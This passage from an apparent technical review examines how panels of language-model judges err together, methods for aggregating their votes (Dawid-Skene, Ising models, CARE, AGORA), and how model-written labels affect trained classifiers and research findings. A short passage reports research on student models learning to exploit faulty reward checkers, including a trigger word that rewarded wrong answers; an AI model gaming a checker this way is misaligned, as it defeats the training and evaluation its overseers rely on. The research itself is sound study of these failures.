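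A source can also distract judges from errors that it doesn't address. Zhou and Lin included claims that contradict themselves. The panel accepted 1.3% of them by majority vote without a source and 13.8% with one.

Unanimity was more reliable in a panel that Amazon used to check product data. In *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), seven models judged 12,726 product descriptions, each with three different prompts, which made 21 judges. They decided whether a description supported a stated fact, such as a laptop stand being silver. A program had written each description to fit an intended label. Experts reviewed 100 items on which all 21 judges agreed with that label and overturned none, which is consistent with an error rate of up to about 4% on such items.

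The judges' errors had a mean correlation of 0.36, which gives about 2.6 effective votes. Scarinci and colleagues nevertheless report that the majority vote was right on 95.0% of items and that no single judge did better. This is not strong evidence for panels, because most of the reference labels were not independent of the panel. On 89% of items, the majority agreed with the intended label, and the researchers accepted that label as correct without review. The majority is therefore right by definition on those items, and any judge that disagreed with it counts as wrong.

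Experts labeled all 1,416 items on which the majority and the intended label differed. The majority was right on 786 (56%), the intended label on 470, and neither on 160. An audit of 400 accepted items suggests that about 2.4% of accepted labels are wrong, which would lower the panel's overall accuracy to about 93%. The disagreements were a good guide to which items needed expert review, but the study can't show whether the panel of 21 judges was better than its best single judge.

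The study compared two inexpensive ways to build a panel. Three models with one prompt each were right on 91.8% of items, while one model with three prompts was right on 89.9%.

### Close votes and failed judges

Close votes are an obvious place for a panel to use outside help. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) had seven judges decide whether 3,241 short programs were correct, then replaced one randomly chosen judge's vote with the result of running a fifth of each program's tests. This could change the outcome only if the original vote was four to three, as it was for 16.2% of the programs.

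The replacement raised accuracy by 11.2 points on those programs and changed nothing on the others. Overall accuracy rose from 82.4% to 84.3%. The effective number of votes went from 2.61 to 2.57, which is well within chance. A panel can therefore become more accurate without any visible change in its effective number of votes. When Shu let the test result decide every close vote, accuracy reached 85.6%.

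The smaller set of tests had the unusual advantage that it could never reject a correct program, because Shu counted a program as correct only if it passed the full set. Another source of evidence might reject some correct programs, and would then help less.

Close votes also contained only 199 of the panel's 569 errors. The panel was wrong more often when the vote was close (38% against 14%), but clear majorities were so much more common that they contained most of the errors. Checking only close votes would miss nearly two-thirds of the errors.

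The panel itself was hard to justify. The tests alone were right on 87.6% of programs, and the best judge, GLM-5-Turbo, on 87.2%. Since 80.4% of the programs were correct, approving every program would have been only two points less accurate than using the panel. Five of the seven judges scored below 80.4%, mostly because they rejected too many correct programs. Shu therefore recommends checking close votes only where something other than accuracy, such as an audit rule, requires a panel.

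Averaging scores also lets one judge that fails badly move a panel's result a long way. Suppose two judges give an answer 4 out of 4, and a third returns garbled output that the software records as 0. The mean is 2.7, while the median is still 4. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) measured how often 13 open models fail this way. On average, 0.6% of outputs were unreadable on one benchmark and 3.4% on another, but the rate reached 33% for the smallest model on prompts in several languages.

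Acharya and colleagues propose replacing the mean with the geometric median, which is the set of scores with the smallest total distance to all the judges' scores. It works well as long as fewer than half of the judges fail. It was more accurate than the mean when they inserted large one-sided errors into the scores, but most of their evidence comes from inserted errors, at rates of up to 50%. When judges make only small random errors, the mean is better. A median also does not protect against a mistake that most of the judges share.

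## Estimating reliability from agreement without reference labels

All of these audits needed reference labels to measure how often a panel was wrong. Without them, we can use the judges' agreement with one another instead, provided that the judges err independently, because a poor judge then agrees less with the others than a good one does.

### Recovering accuracy from three judges

Suppose that judges A, B and C answer yes or no, that half of the correct answers are yes, and that each judge is equally accurate on both kinds of item. Suppose also that their errors are conditionally independent. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if A's accuracy is a and B's is b,

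agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Doubling this and subtracting one gives a simple product:

2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

Sensitivity and specificity both equal accuracy here, so 2a − 1 is A's value of Youden's J. The agreement rate of each pair therefore gives the product of two Js. Write AB for 2 × agreement − 1 between A and B, and likewise for the other pairs. Then

J of A = √(AB × AC ÷ BC)

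because the Js of B and C cancel out. If the true accuracies are 80%, 80% and 70%, the judges agree at these rates:

| Pair | Agreement | 2 × agreement − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 68% | 0.36 |
| A and C | 62% | 0.24 |
| B and C | 62% | 0.24 |

The formula gives A and B a J of √(0.36 × 0.24 ÷ 0.24) = 0.6, which is an accuracy of 80%. It gives C a J of √(0.24 × 0.24 ÷ 0.36) = 0.4, or 70%. These estimates exactly match the judges' true accuracies, and we didn't need reference labels to calculate them. However, judges with accuracies of 20%, 20% and 30% would agree at the same rates, so we also have to assume that the judges do better than guessing.

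Now suppose that A and B keep their 80% accuracy but share mistakes. Out of 100 items, both are right on 75, both are wrong on 15, and they split on 10. C still errs independently. A and B now agree on 90% of items, which raises AB to 0.8 and leaves AC and BC unchanged:

J of A = √(0.8 × 0.24 ÷ 0.24) = 0.89, an accuracy of 95%

J of C = √(0.24 × 0.24 ÷ 0.8) = 0.27, an accuracy of 63%

The shared mistakes of A and B raise their estimated accuracies by 15 points and lower the estimate for C, which doesn't make those mistakes, by 7 points. The three agreement rates don't show this error, because three unknown accuracies can fit them perfectly.

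A fourth judge makes it possible to check whether the errors are independent, because four judges have six agreement rates but only four unknown accuracies. If all the errors are independent, AB × CD must equal AC × BD. Adding an independent judge D who is right 75% of the time gives 0.16 for AB × CD and 0.07 for AC × BD, so the four judges' errors are not all independent.

The check misses mistakes that all the judges share equally, because agreement only measures how closely judges follow whatever they have in common. Suppose each judge compares two answers and, independently of the others, picks the one that looks more carefully written 94.7% of the time, and that answer is correct 83.5% of the time. Each judge is then right on 80% of items, but any two agree on 90%, and the formula estimates each judge's accuracy at 95%. More judges or more items would not expose the problem, because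 judges with 95% accuracy would produce the same pattern of votes if the careful-looking answer were always correct.

### The Dawid-Skene algorithm

The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a more general method in 1979. It allows any number of judges and labels, unequal classes, and different error rates on positive and negative items, but it still assumes conditional independence. If we knew the true labels, we could count each judge's mistakes, and if we knew the judges' error rates, we could calculate how likely each label is. The algorithm alternates between these two calculations. For yes-or-no items, it works as follows:

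1. Start with a rough probability tᵢ that each item i is positive, such as the share of judges who said yes.
2. In the maximization step, estimate the error rates as if those probabilities were correct. With vᵢⱼ equal to 1 if judge j said yes to item i and 0 otherwise,

   share of positives π = average of tᵢ

   sensitivity of judge j = sum of tᵢvᵢⱼ ÷ sum of tᵢ

   specificity of judge j = sum of (1 − tᵢ)(1 − vᵢⱼ) ÷ sum of (1 − tᵢ)

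3. In the expectation step, use the error rates to update the probabilities:

   tᵢ = πPᵢ ÷ (πPᵢ + (1 − π)Nᵢ)

Pᵢ is the probability of the item's votes if the item is positive. It is the product of the sensitivity of each judge who said yes and one minus the sensitivity of each judge who said no. Nᵢ is the probability of the votes if the item is negative. It is the product of one minus the specificity of each judge who said yes and the specificity of each judge who said no.
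4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

With more than two labels, a full confusion matrix for each judge replaces sensitivity and specificity.

The multiplication in step 3 assumes conditional independence, so the algorithm gives too much weight to judges who err together. Suppose it starts from the majority vote in the version of the example where A and B share mistakes. A and B form the majority whenever they agree, so each matches it on 95% of items, while C matches it on 67%. The next expectation step therefore gives A and B more weight than C, which moves the probabilities closer to their shared answers and lowers C's estimated accuracy again. With enough items, the algorithm settles on estimates of 95% for A, 95% for B and 63% for C, the same wrong answer as the three-judge formula gives.

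The probability that it gives each label is even further off. Suppose that A and B say yes and C says no. With the estimated accuracies, the odds in favor of yes are

(0.947 ÷ 0.053)² × (0.366 ÷ 0.634) ≈ 185 to 1

which is a probability of 99.5%. In fact, A and B are both right and C is wrong on 0.75 × 0.30 = 22.5% of items, while A and B are both wrong and C is right on 0.15 × 0.70 = 10.5%. The true probability of yes is therefore 22.5 ÷ 33, or 68%.

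### Overconfidence on real panels

Real panels show the same overconfidence. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, combined the verdicts of 38 judges on the 350 answer pairs in JudgeBench and measured log loss, the average of −ln(probability given to the correct answer). Lower scores are better, and confident mistakes raise the score sharply. Giving each answer in a pair a probability of 0.5 scores 0.69.

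| Method | Accuracy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Share of judges voting for the answer | 70.4% | 0.57 |
| Dawid-Skene | 70.9% | 1.68 |
| Accuracies measured on reference labels, independence assumed | 73.9% | 1.22 |

Assigning a probability of 70.9% to every Dawid-Skene verdict would give a log loss of about 0.60. The actual loss is 1.68, not far from the 2.0 that would result from assigning 99.9% to every verdict. The method in the last row takes each judge's accuracy from reference labels, so it can't overrate judges for agreeing with one another, but it still combines their votes as if they were independent. Its log loss is also worse than that from assigning 50% to every verdict, which suggests that the independence assumption is part of the problem.

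Gorbett and colleagues found that Dawid-Skene also underestimates error rates. Two models can't both accept a false claim more often than either does alone, so the share of false claims that both accept should not exceed the lower of their two estimated error rates. For the models' text answers, the measured share exceeded this limit in 132 of 379 comparisons across four datasets, including 51 of 78 on movie reviews.

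Overconfidence matters less when people only need the most likely label. Even then, Dawid-Skene beat a simple majority vote on only one of the four datasets Kohli tested with nine judges.

### Modelling which judges vote together

One way to relax the independence assumption is to estimate which judges tend to vote together. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, borrow a model that physicists use for magnets, in which neighboring atoms tend to point the same way. For a given true label, the probability of a set of votes is proportional to

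exp(sum over judges of hⱼvⱼ + sum over pairs of wⱼₖvⱼvₖ)

The number hⱼ describes how readily judge j says yes to items with that label, and the coupling wⱼₖ describes how much judges j and k tend to say yes together. If every coupling is zero, the judges are conditionally independent.

The couplings between judges can be the same for both labels or different for each. If they are the same, they cancel when we compare the two labels, and the best rule is still a weighted vote, but its threshold depends on the couplings. If they differ, the best rule also depends on which pairs of judges said yes together. The model with different couplings has 43 unknowns for six judges, compared with 13 for Dawid-Skene, and the number of unknowns grows with the square of the number of judges.

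Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that ignoring dependence between judges can cause errors that adding more judges won't remove. Suppose each judge in a very large panel says yes to 70% of positive items and 30% of negative ones. On negative items the judges vote almost independently, so about 30% of them say yes to each item. On positive items their votes are strongly correlated, so 90% of them say yes on three quarters of these items and only 10% do on the rest. A method that assumes independence treats a 10% yes vote as stronger evidence of a negative item than a 30% yes vote, so it gets a quarter of the positive items wrong, however large the panel is. A method that accounts for the dependence labels these items positive, because only positive items produce a 10% yes vote in such a large panel, and its error rate approaches zero.

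The theorem compares methods that already know the judges' error rates, and the better one also knows how their votes depend on each other. Balasubramanian and colleagues leave open whether a procedure will learn this dependence from unlabelled votes. In their small numerical example, assuming independence reverses the verdict, giving "yes" a probability of 97% when the correct figure is 4%, even though the calculation uses each judge's exact error rates. The example is extreme, since two of its three judges are worse than guessing.

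They then tested the model on yes-or-no verdicts from six judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. The judges decided whether a passage answered a question, whether an online comment was toxic, and whether a news summary was accurate. The table gives the share of correct labels:

| Method | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 80% | 69% | 60% |
| Weighted vote, independence assumed | 82% | 72% | 61% |
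| Ising model, same couplings for both labels | 88% | 77% | 64% |
| Ising model, different couplings | 90% | 79% | 68% |

The full model gained seven or eight points over the weighted vote on every task without reference labels, a large improvement from votes the researchers already had. But it needed 1,000 to 3,000 unlabelled items to learn the couplings. The result for summaries is still poor, because about half of the summaries were accurate, so guessing would get about half right.

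The Ising model would not help with the judges who all choose the careful-looking answer. Their shared preference for that answer explains all of their agreement, so there is no remaining dependence between their votes for the model to estimate.

### Separating quality from shared preferences

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) addresses preferences that many judges share, such as a liking for long answers. It models each score as the result of the answer's true quality and one or more confounders, other features that influence several judges at once.

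For numerical scores, CARE starts from the inverse of the covariance matrix of the judges' scores, which shows how closely two judges' scores move together after accounting for all the other judges. It splits this matrix into a part with few non-zero entries, which represents direct links between particular judges, and a part that represents hidden factors affecting many judges. CARE treats the strongest hidden factor as quality and gives the most weight to the judges whose scores it affects most.

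For yes-or-no labels and preferences, another version sorts the judges into three groups that are roughly independent once quality and the confounder are known. The groups replace A, B and C in the three-judge calculation. There are now four hidden states instead of two, because an answer can be good or bad and can have the confounding feature or lack it.

CARE depends on quality being the strongest factor shared by the judges' scores. If length affects those scores more than quality does, CARE will treat length as quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify the quality factor when this is a concern.

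The tests of CARE used 11 to 20 small judges on 12 tasks from public datasets. CARE had the lowest average error on all six tasks with numerical scores. The largest reported reduction, 26.8%, is relative to majority voting on UltraFeedback, a set of rated chatbot answers. Averaging the judges' scores is a more natural choice for ratings, and CARE's error on UltraFeedback was about 9% lower than that of the plain average. Across the six tasks, the reduction relative to the plain average ranged from 5% to 33%.

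One of the two versions of CARE was the best method on five of the six tasks with yes-or-no labels or preferences, but it was not always the same version. On a set of preferences from Reddit, the version with three groups was right 69.5% of the time, compared with 62.6% for a simple majority and 54.3% for the other version. Someone without reference labels would have to choose between the two versions in advance.

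Zhao and colleagues also gave the judges worthless answers that are known to fool them. When the whole answer was "Thought process:", the majority accepted it 67% of the time and CARE never did. When it was "Solution", the majority accepted it 56% of the time and CARE 37%. The test contained only wrong answers, so it doesn't show whether CARE also rejected more correct ones.

### Repeated answers from one model

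Dependence is strongest when all the votes come from one model. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked seven open models to judge 250 answers ten times each, under three prompts. On the 150 items in the easier of two datasets, two ratings of the same item by the same model correlated at 0.50 to 0.93, after accounting for whether the answer was correct. Ten ratings were therefore worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

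The usual method for estimating error rates from repeated ratings is a simple relative of Dawid-Skene. It counts the yeses among an item's ten ratings and assumes that the ratings are independent. A model that repeats its mistakes gives many wrong answers ten yeses and many correct answers none. If the ratings were independent, those counts would imply that the model almost never errs. In all 42 combinations of model, prompt and dataset, the method underestimated the total error rate (false acceptances plus false rejections), typically by 31 points. Its 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate never contained the value measured with human labels.

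Zhang and Martinez instead let the probability of a yes vary between items, following a beta distribution. The mean of the distribution is the false acceptance rate for wrong answers and the sensitivity for correct ones. An extra parameter, the correlation between two ratings of the same item, sets how much the probability varies. This beta-binomial model generally needs at least five ratings per item, whereas the simpler model needs three.

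On the easier dataset, the new intervals contained the actual false acceptance rate in 90% of cases, but they were 53 percentage points wide on average, compared with four points for the old ones. On the harder dataset, the new intervals contained the rate in 57% of cases. Most of the failures there came from judges that accepted wrong answers at least as often as correct ones, which violates the assumption that judges do better than guessing.

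The beta-binomial model also underestimates error when repeated ratings are highly correlated. In a simulation with a true total error rate of 25 points, ten ratings per item and a correlation of 0.75, its estimate averaged 15 points, compared with 8 for the simpler model. Correlations that high were common among the real judges. The beta-binomial model is a clear improvement, but its main benefit is to show how little ten answers from one language model reveal about that model's accuracy. It also covers only repeated ratings by a single language model, so it can't correct for mistakes that different models share.

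### Unequal judges on a rating scale

Many panels rate answers on a scale, for example from 1 to 5. Dawid-Skene then has to estimate 20 probabilities for each judge, which is difficult with only a few hundred items. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, reduces this to five numbers by using the fact that the ratings are in order. The probability that a judge gives an item of quality θ a rating of k or higher is

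1 ÷ (1 + e^−(αθ − βₖ))

where α is the judge's reliability and the thresholds βₖ describe how strict the judge is. The ratings of a judge with a large α rise sharply with quality, while those of a judge with an α near zero barely depend on it. The algorithm estimates quality and reliability in turn, much as Dawid-Skene does. When judges rate several qualities, such as coherence and relevance, it also uses the ratings of one to improve the estimates of another.

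AGORA assumes that judges are independent once the item's quality is known, so it accounts for judges that differ in reliability but not for mistakes they share. Ahn acknowledges that AGORA's scores inherit any bias that all the judges share.

Ahn compared it with other methods on 100 random panels of five judges. This also provides an outside test of Dawid-Skene and CARE. The table gives the rank correlation with human ratings for news summaries, chatbot replies and translations, using either 50 items or the full dataset:

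| Method | Summaries, 50 | Summaries, all | Replies, 50 | Replies, all | Translations, 50 | Translations, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.518 | 0.543 | 0.715 | 0.703 | 0.441 | 0.434 |
| Dawid-Skene | 0.514 | 0.561 | 0.702 | 0.717 | 0.420 | 0.438 |
| CARE | 0.518 | 0.559 | 0.701 | 0.709 | 0.436 | 0.437 |
| Average without the judge that agrees least | 0.538 | 0.562 | 0.719 | 0.710 | 0.452 | 0.437 |
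| AGORA | 0.545 | 0.568 | 0.728 | 0.729 | 0.450 | 0.439 |

AGORA beat the plain average in at least 95% of the panels for each dataset and size, but the gains were small. On summaries, dropping the judge that agreed least with the others achieved most of the improvement. With 50 items, Dawid-Skene and CARE did no better than the plain average. CARE may be at a disadvantage here because it has to find hidden factors in the scores of only five judges, while its own tests used 11 to 20.

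AGORA still beat the plain average in 96% of the panels that contained two judges from the same family. This is reassuring about how AGORA ranks answers, but doesn't show that it handles shared mistakes, because the plain average contains them too.

### Accepting a statement and its contradiction

All of these methods need some assumption about how judges err. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove, without any such assumption, that two models share mistakes. They ask each model about a statement and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". Exactly one is true. If both models accept both statements, they have both accepted the false one, which shows a shared mistake without a reference label.

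Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false statement in ten of them. In six of those ten, both also accept the true statement. These contradictions prove that the models share at least six mistakes. The actual number is ten, but finding that out requires reference labels.

The method can't detect a shared mistake when at least one of the models answers consistently. The hardest case is a shared flip, in which both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, so their answers look exactly like those of two models that are right. Gorbett and colleagues prove that the models' verdicts alone can't raise the guaranteed minimum, because each consistent pair of answers could be right or wrong. There is no useful maximum either, because without labels every statement that both models accept might be false.

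The researchers tried the test on four datasets. When the models answered in text, contradictions revealed 71% to 98% of the false statements that both models in a pair had accepted, partly because the models answered yes too readily. The share fell to 30% to 78% after the researchers raised the threshold for a yes, so that the models accepted no more statements than probes of their internal activity did. For the probes, which had been trained on both members of each statement pair, the share was 5% to 77%. The test therefore works worst on judges that answer consistently, even though those judges may share many mistakes.

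With the higher threshold, 8% to 37% of the statements that two models jointly accepted were false on three of the datasets. Contradictions alone proved that at least 2% to 11% were false. The guarantee also fails if a pair is badly written and both statements are true. Many tasks, such as grading an essay, have no clear opposite statement.

### What a few reference labels add

A few reference labels can settle some questions that agreement can't, but they don't improve every estimate. Zhang and Martinez added the correct answers for 10% of items (only 10 to 15 labels) to their beta-binomial model. Where the judge was better than guessing, the average error in the estimated share of correct answers fell from 12 percentage points to 3. But the chance that the model rated a random correct answer as more likely to be correct than a random wrong one also fell, from 81% to 75%, because with so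 few labels it sometimes got the direction of the judge's errors backwards.

The improvement from 12 points to 3 is too optimistic. The researchers chose the labelled items so that their share of correct answers matched the whole sample's, which requires knowing the answers beforehand. With 15 randomly chosen items, half of them correct on average, the share of correct answers alone has a standard error of 13 points.

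Labels can also help to decide which judges to keep. Li compared using the five most accurate judges with using all of them, and found that the better choice depended on calibration. Calibration means adjusting a method's probabilities so that, for example, verdicts with a stated probability of 80% are right 80% of the time. Li used half of each dataset's labels to measure the judges' accuracy and to fit a curve that turns a raw probability p into

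1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a ln p + b ln(1 − p) + c))

The other half of the labels tested the result. The table gives the log loss:

| Dataset | Judges | Top five, raw | All, raw | Top five, calibrated | All, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 38 | 0.58 | 1.22 | 0.019 | 0.016 |
| RewardBench | 104 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| RewardBench 2 | 174 | 0.68 | 1.45 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

Before calibration, the top five did much better than the full panel. Their raw accuracy on JudgeBench was also higher, at 79% compared with 74%. After calibration, the full panel had the lower loss on all three datasets and on a fourth, LLMBar. Li concludes that people with some reference labels should calibrate all their judges instead of discarding the weak ones.

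An extra judge can hurt when labels are limited, because we have to estimate how much to trust each judge, and every added judge is another chance to get that wrong. If we knew exactly how the correct answer depends on the votes, an extra judge could never hurt, since we could ignore it. Even a judge that is right only 30% of the time would be useful, because reversing its verdicts gives 70%.

The calibrated losses are also too low to trust. A wrong verdict adds at least 0.69 to the total loss, so an average of 0.016 means that at most 2.3% of the verdicts were wrong. Before calibration, the same votes were wrong on 26% of JudgeBench pairs. A calibration curve normally keeps the probabilities in the same order and only moves the threshold between no and yes, which should not remove nearly all the mistakes. Perhaps the data recorded the correct answer on the same side in nearly every pair,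 and the curve learned which side usually wins. If so, the difference between 0.019 and 0.016 would be little evidence on whether to keep weak judges. Judged by raw accuracy, the top five are better for choosing a single label.

A safer way to use a small number of labels is to treat the panel's combined verdict as if it came from one annotator. Researchers can then measure its error rates and correct its scores as they would for a single judge, without assuming how its members depend on each other. They can also measure how accurate the panel is when its votes split in a particular way. In the example where A and B share mistakes, they outvote C on about 33 of every 100 items. Dawid-Skene gives their verdict on those items a 99.5% probability of being correct, so it should be wrong on none of the 33 or perhaps one. A person who labels 100 random items would typically find about ten mistakes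 among the 33 or so where A and B outvote C. The 95% interval for the accuracy of these verdicts would be wide, from about 50% to 80%, but it would rule out 99.5%.

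## Effects of model-written labels on trained models and research findings

The harm that wrong labels do depends on which items are mislabeled as well as how often labels are wrong.

Suppose a company trains a small student model to sort customer messages into "billing" and "login". One teacher mislabels a random 10% of the training messages. Another mislabels only the billing messages that mention a password, which also make up 10% of the total:

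| Kind of message | Messages | Labelled "billing", random errors | Labelled "billing", systematic errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing, no password | 400 | 360 | 400 |
| Billing, mentions a password | 100 | 90 | 0 |
| Login | 500 | 50 | 0 |

A good student learns the most common label for each kind of message. The first teacher's most common label is right for all three kinds, so the student can become more accurate than its teacher. The second teacher labels every billing message that mentions a password "login", so the student learns that rule, and more messages labeled by the same teacher would only reinforce it.

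The theory supports this distinction. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (2018) gives conditions under which the best prediction of the noisy label is also the best prediction of the true one. With two classes and the same error rate for every item, this holds if fewer than half of the labels are wrong. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, study error rates that vary from item to item. They prove that without any clean labels or strong assumptions about the data, a student's worst-case error stays proportional to the average share of wrong labels.

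Random wrong labels push a neural network's weights in conflicting directions and largely cancel out, while correct labels push them in the same direction. *Can VLM Pseudo-Labels Train a Time-Series QA Model That Outperforms the VLM?* (2025) cites an experiment in which image classifiers stayed above 90% accuracy with 100 noisy labels for every original one. It also cites evidence that networks learn from the correct majority first and fit the wrong labels later, so training for too long can undo some of the benefit.

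Adding teachers doesn't correct a mistake they all share. If three teachers all mislabel the billing messages that mention a password, their majority vote does too. If their mistakes were random and independent, the vote would cut the error rate from 10% to 2.8%, but the student could have averaged out most of those mistakes anyway. Voting is therefore least useful against the errors that harm the student most, and models often share such errors.

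### Small classifiers trained on model labels

Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, trained the small language model RoBERTa on labels from two teachers, versions of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The four datasets covered movie reviews, product categories, political manifestos and abusive tweets. They repeated each training run five times and also recorded how often all five students gave the same answer:

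| Dataset | Accuracy, reference labels | Accuracy, 3B teacher | Accuracy, 7B teacher | Same answer in all runs, reference labels | Same answer, 3B | Same answer, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 93.8% | 93.3% | 93.0% | 90% | 90% | 87% |
| Products | 96.3% | 66.1% | 92.7% | 95% | 70% | 69% |
| Manifestos | 83.6% | 66.0% | 71.5% | 82% | 50% | 30% |
| Tweets | 91.1% | 86.9% | 83.9% | 89% | 47% | 77% |

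The 30-point drop on products nearly disappeared with the larger teacher, but the students remained just as unstable. On the tweets, the larger teacher's students were less accurate than the smaller teacher's. Both teachers are small and dated, so the size of these losses is weak evidence about current large models.

Lu and Smith explain the results by splitting the student's error into two approximate parts: the gap between the true labels and the teacher's, and the gap between the teacher's labels and what the student learns. More training data shrinks only the second part, which would explain why students trained on model labels stopped improving early.

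Fixed mistakes inherited from the teacher can't explain everything, though, because students would repeat them in every run. If five students were each 92.7% accurate on products and made independent mistakes, all five would be right on about 69% of items (0.927⁵). The 7B teacher's students all agreed almost exactly that often, so most of their mistakes seem to have changed from run to run. Lu and Smith suggest that small fluctuations in training matter more where the teacher's labels are far from the truth.

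Replacing the 7B teacher's lowest-confidence labels with reference labels did not raise accuracy on products, manifestos or tweets. Prompting the teacher several times with different examples, and replacing the labels that changed, recovered between 68% and 84% of the lost accuracy on those datasets. People supplied the replacements, so this method helps identify which labels to check but still requires human work.

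### How much label error a student tolerates

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, deliberately added wrong labels. Their student model reads a message and a question with fixed options, then gives each option a probability. They trained it on 2,818 messages that Qwen3.8-27B had written and labelled, and tested it on 1,065 more from the same source. Its accuracy was 86.9% without added errors.

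Some runs replaced labels with a random wrong option. Another run always replaced them with the wrong option that models trained on the original labels most often favored, so a mislabeled login question, for example, was always labeled as a password question.

| Wrong labels added | Random wrong option | Easily confused option |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.2 points | not run |
| 20% | −3.4 points | −7.4 points |
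| 40% | −8.7 points | not run |

Khan and Misri looked for a realistic error rate by having a model from another family label the test messages. It disagreed with the original labels on 3.5% of the messages. They estimate that random errors at this rate would lower scores by about 0.1 points, and errors between easily confused labels by about 1.3 points.

Khan and Misri trained no student with 3.5% wrong labels, so they interpolated both estimates. They drew a straight line from the result without added errors to the nearest noisy result, which gives 0.2 × 3.5 ÷ 10 = 0.07 points for random errors and 7.4 × 3.5 ÷ 20 = 1.3 points for errors between easily confused options. Each noisy result comes from a single training run. The 95% interval for the run with 10% random errors went from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 1.4, so the 0.07 points can't be distinguished from zero. The 1.3 points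 may be too high. Random errors caused almost no loss up to 10% and much more after that, and if errors between easily confused options follow a similar pattern, a straight line overstates the loss at 3.5%.

Even the errors between easily confused labels were milder than the password mistake in the example. Khan and Misri chose at random which messages to mislabel, so the correct label still outnumbered the wrong one by about four to one. With enough data, a student could average out such errors. Consistent with this, 20% random errors lowered the student's score by 5.6 points with half of the training messages but only 3.4 with all of them. A teacher that mislabels the same kind of message every time could do more lasting damage.

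The study would also miss any mistakes that Qwen makes consistently. Qwen screened its own labels in a second pass, so a mistake it made both times would remain in the training and test data and count as correct.

Systematic errors can be worse in reinforcement learning, where the student model generates its own answers and a checker, sometimes another model, determines which ones to reward. If the student produces a kind of wrong answer that the checker accepts, training makes such answers more common. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers, found that random errors mostly slow learning, while students can learn to exploit structured ones.

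However, a student model learns to exploit a labeling mistake only if the mistake is rewarded often enough. In one experiment in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), the word "python" could trigger a reward for a wrong answer. Training collapsed when the trigger always worked. When it worked 80% of the time, learning was much slower but did not collapse completely, and at 50% the student did not exploit the trigger.

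### Keeping teachers separate and allowing several labels

Instead of voting before training, researchers can keep each annotator's labels separate and let the student learn whom to trust. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, give each annotator a reliability β between 0 and 1, which they estimate while training the student. For a task with K options,

probability of the annotator's label = β × student's probability for that label + (1 − β) ÷ K

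If β is close to 0, the formula treats the label as a random guess, and the label barely affects the student. On three datasets with real crowd labels, REALM beat the best alternative by an average of 2.9 points. The alternatives included majority voting and Dawid-Skene. The comparison favored REALM because the researchers kept only the most and least accurate annotators. All the annotators were people or simulations.

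The method also helped in simulations where each annotator made its own predictable mistakes. But like Dawid-Skene, it can overrate annotators that share a mistake, and the student then learns that mistake.

Human labels can anchor a student model that also learns from other models' labels. In *Heuristic-Free Multi-Teacher Learning*, Nguyen, Chu and colleagues (2024) trained a student to predict a teacher's confidence in a label, given the item and the teacher's name. After training, the student can predict what a human annotator would say. Performance was measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a model finds most of the relevant items with few false alarms. On images, the student reached 84%, compared with 82.2% for its best model teacher, Google's Gemini. On videos, performance rose from 75.6% with human labels alone to 80.0% with six more sources of labels.

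These results show that extra teachers can help, but they don't show that keeping the teachers separate is the reason, because the study didn't test combining the same labels by a vote. The student also learned from about two million human-labelled images and videos, while Gemini worked from only a prompt.

A single teacher model can also give more information by listing several possible labels. In *Prompt Candidates, then Distill*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 for every label that might fit an item. The student model starts with equal weight on each candidate, then gradually shifts weight towards those that fit the patterns it has learned from other items.

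On TREC, a set of questions sorted by topic, the teacher's single label was right 71% of the time, while its list, which averaged 1.7 labels per question, contained the right label 89% of the time. Training on the lists instead of the single labels raised the student's accuracy on new questions from 81.0% to 87.8%. Across six datasets, the average gain was 2.6 points. Sampling the teacher 40 times and keeping every answer worked less well on TREC. The answers included the right label 84% of the time, and the student reached 82.3% accuracy.

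This method can't recover a correct label that is missing from the teacher's candidates. On a set of banking questions, the student reached 76.0%, compared with 93.3% using human labels.

### Bias in research findings

Researchers who use model labels as data put them straight into a statistical analysis, often a comparison between groups, so there may be no student model to average out the errors.

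Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated a study of 10,000 patients who received either a new antibiotic or a comparison drug. An annotator reads each patient's notes and records whether they mention a side effect. The true effect of the new drug is 1.0 on the log-odds scale, which means that it multiplies the odds of a side effect by 2.7. One annotator flips 15% of all labels at random. The others only miss side effects, but they miss more of them in one group. The recorded rates below follow from the simulation's settings:

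| | Random errors | Misses more on the new drug | Misses more on the comparison drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85.0% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| Side effects missed, new drug | 15% | 25% | 3% |
| Side effects missed, comparison drug | 15% | 1% | 30% |
| Recorded rate, new drug (true rate 50%) | 50% | 38% | 49% |
| Recorded rate, comparison drug (true rate 30%) | 36% | 30% | 21% |
| **Estimated effect (true effect 1.0)** | **0.62** | **0.37** | **1.43** |

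The first annotator's random errors shrink the gap between the groups from 20 points to 14, because its J is 0.7. The second annotator is right far more often, but it misses a quarter of the side effects in the new drug's group and almost none in the other, so the new drug looks much safer than it is. The third annotator makes the new drug look more dangerous.

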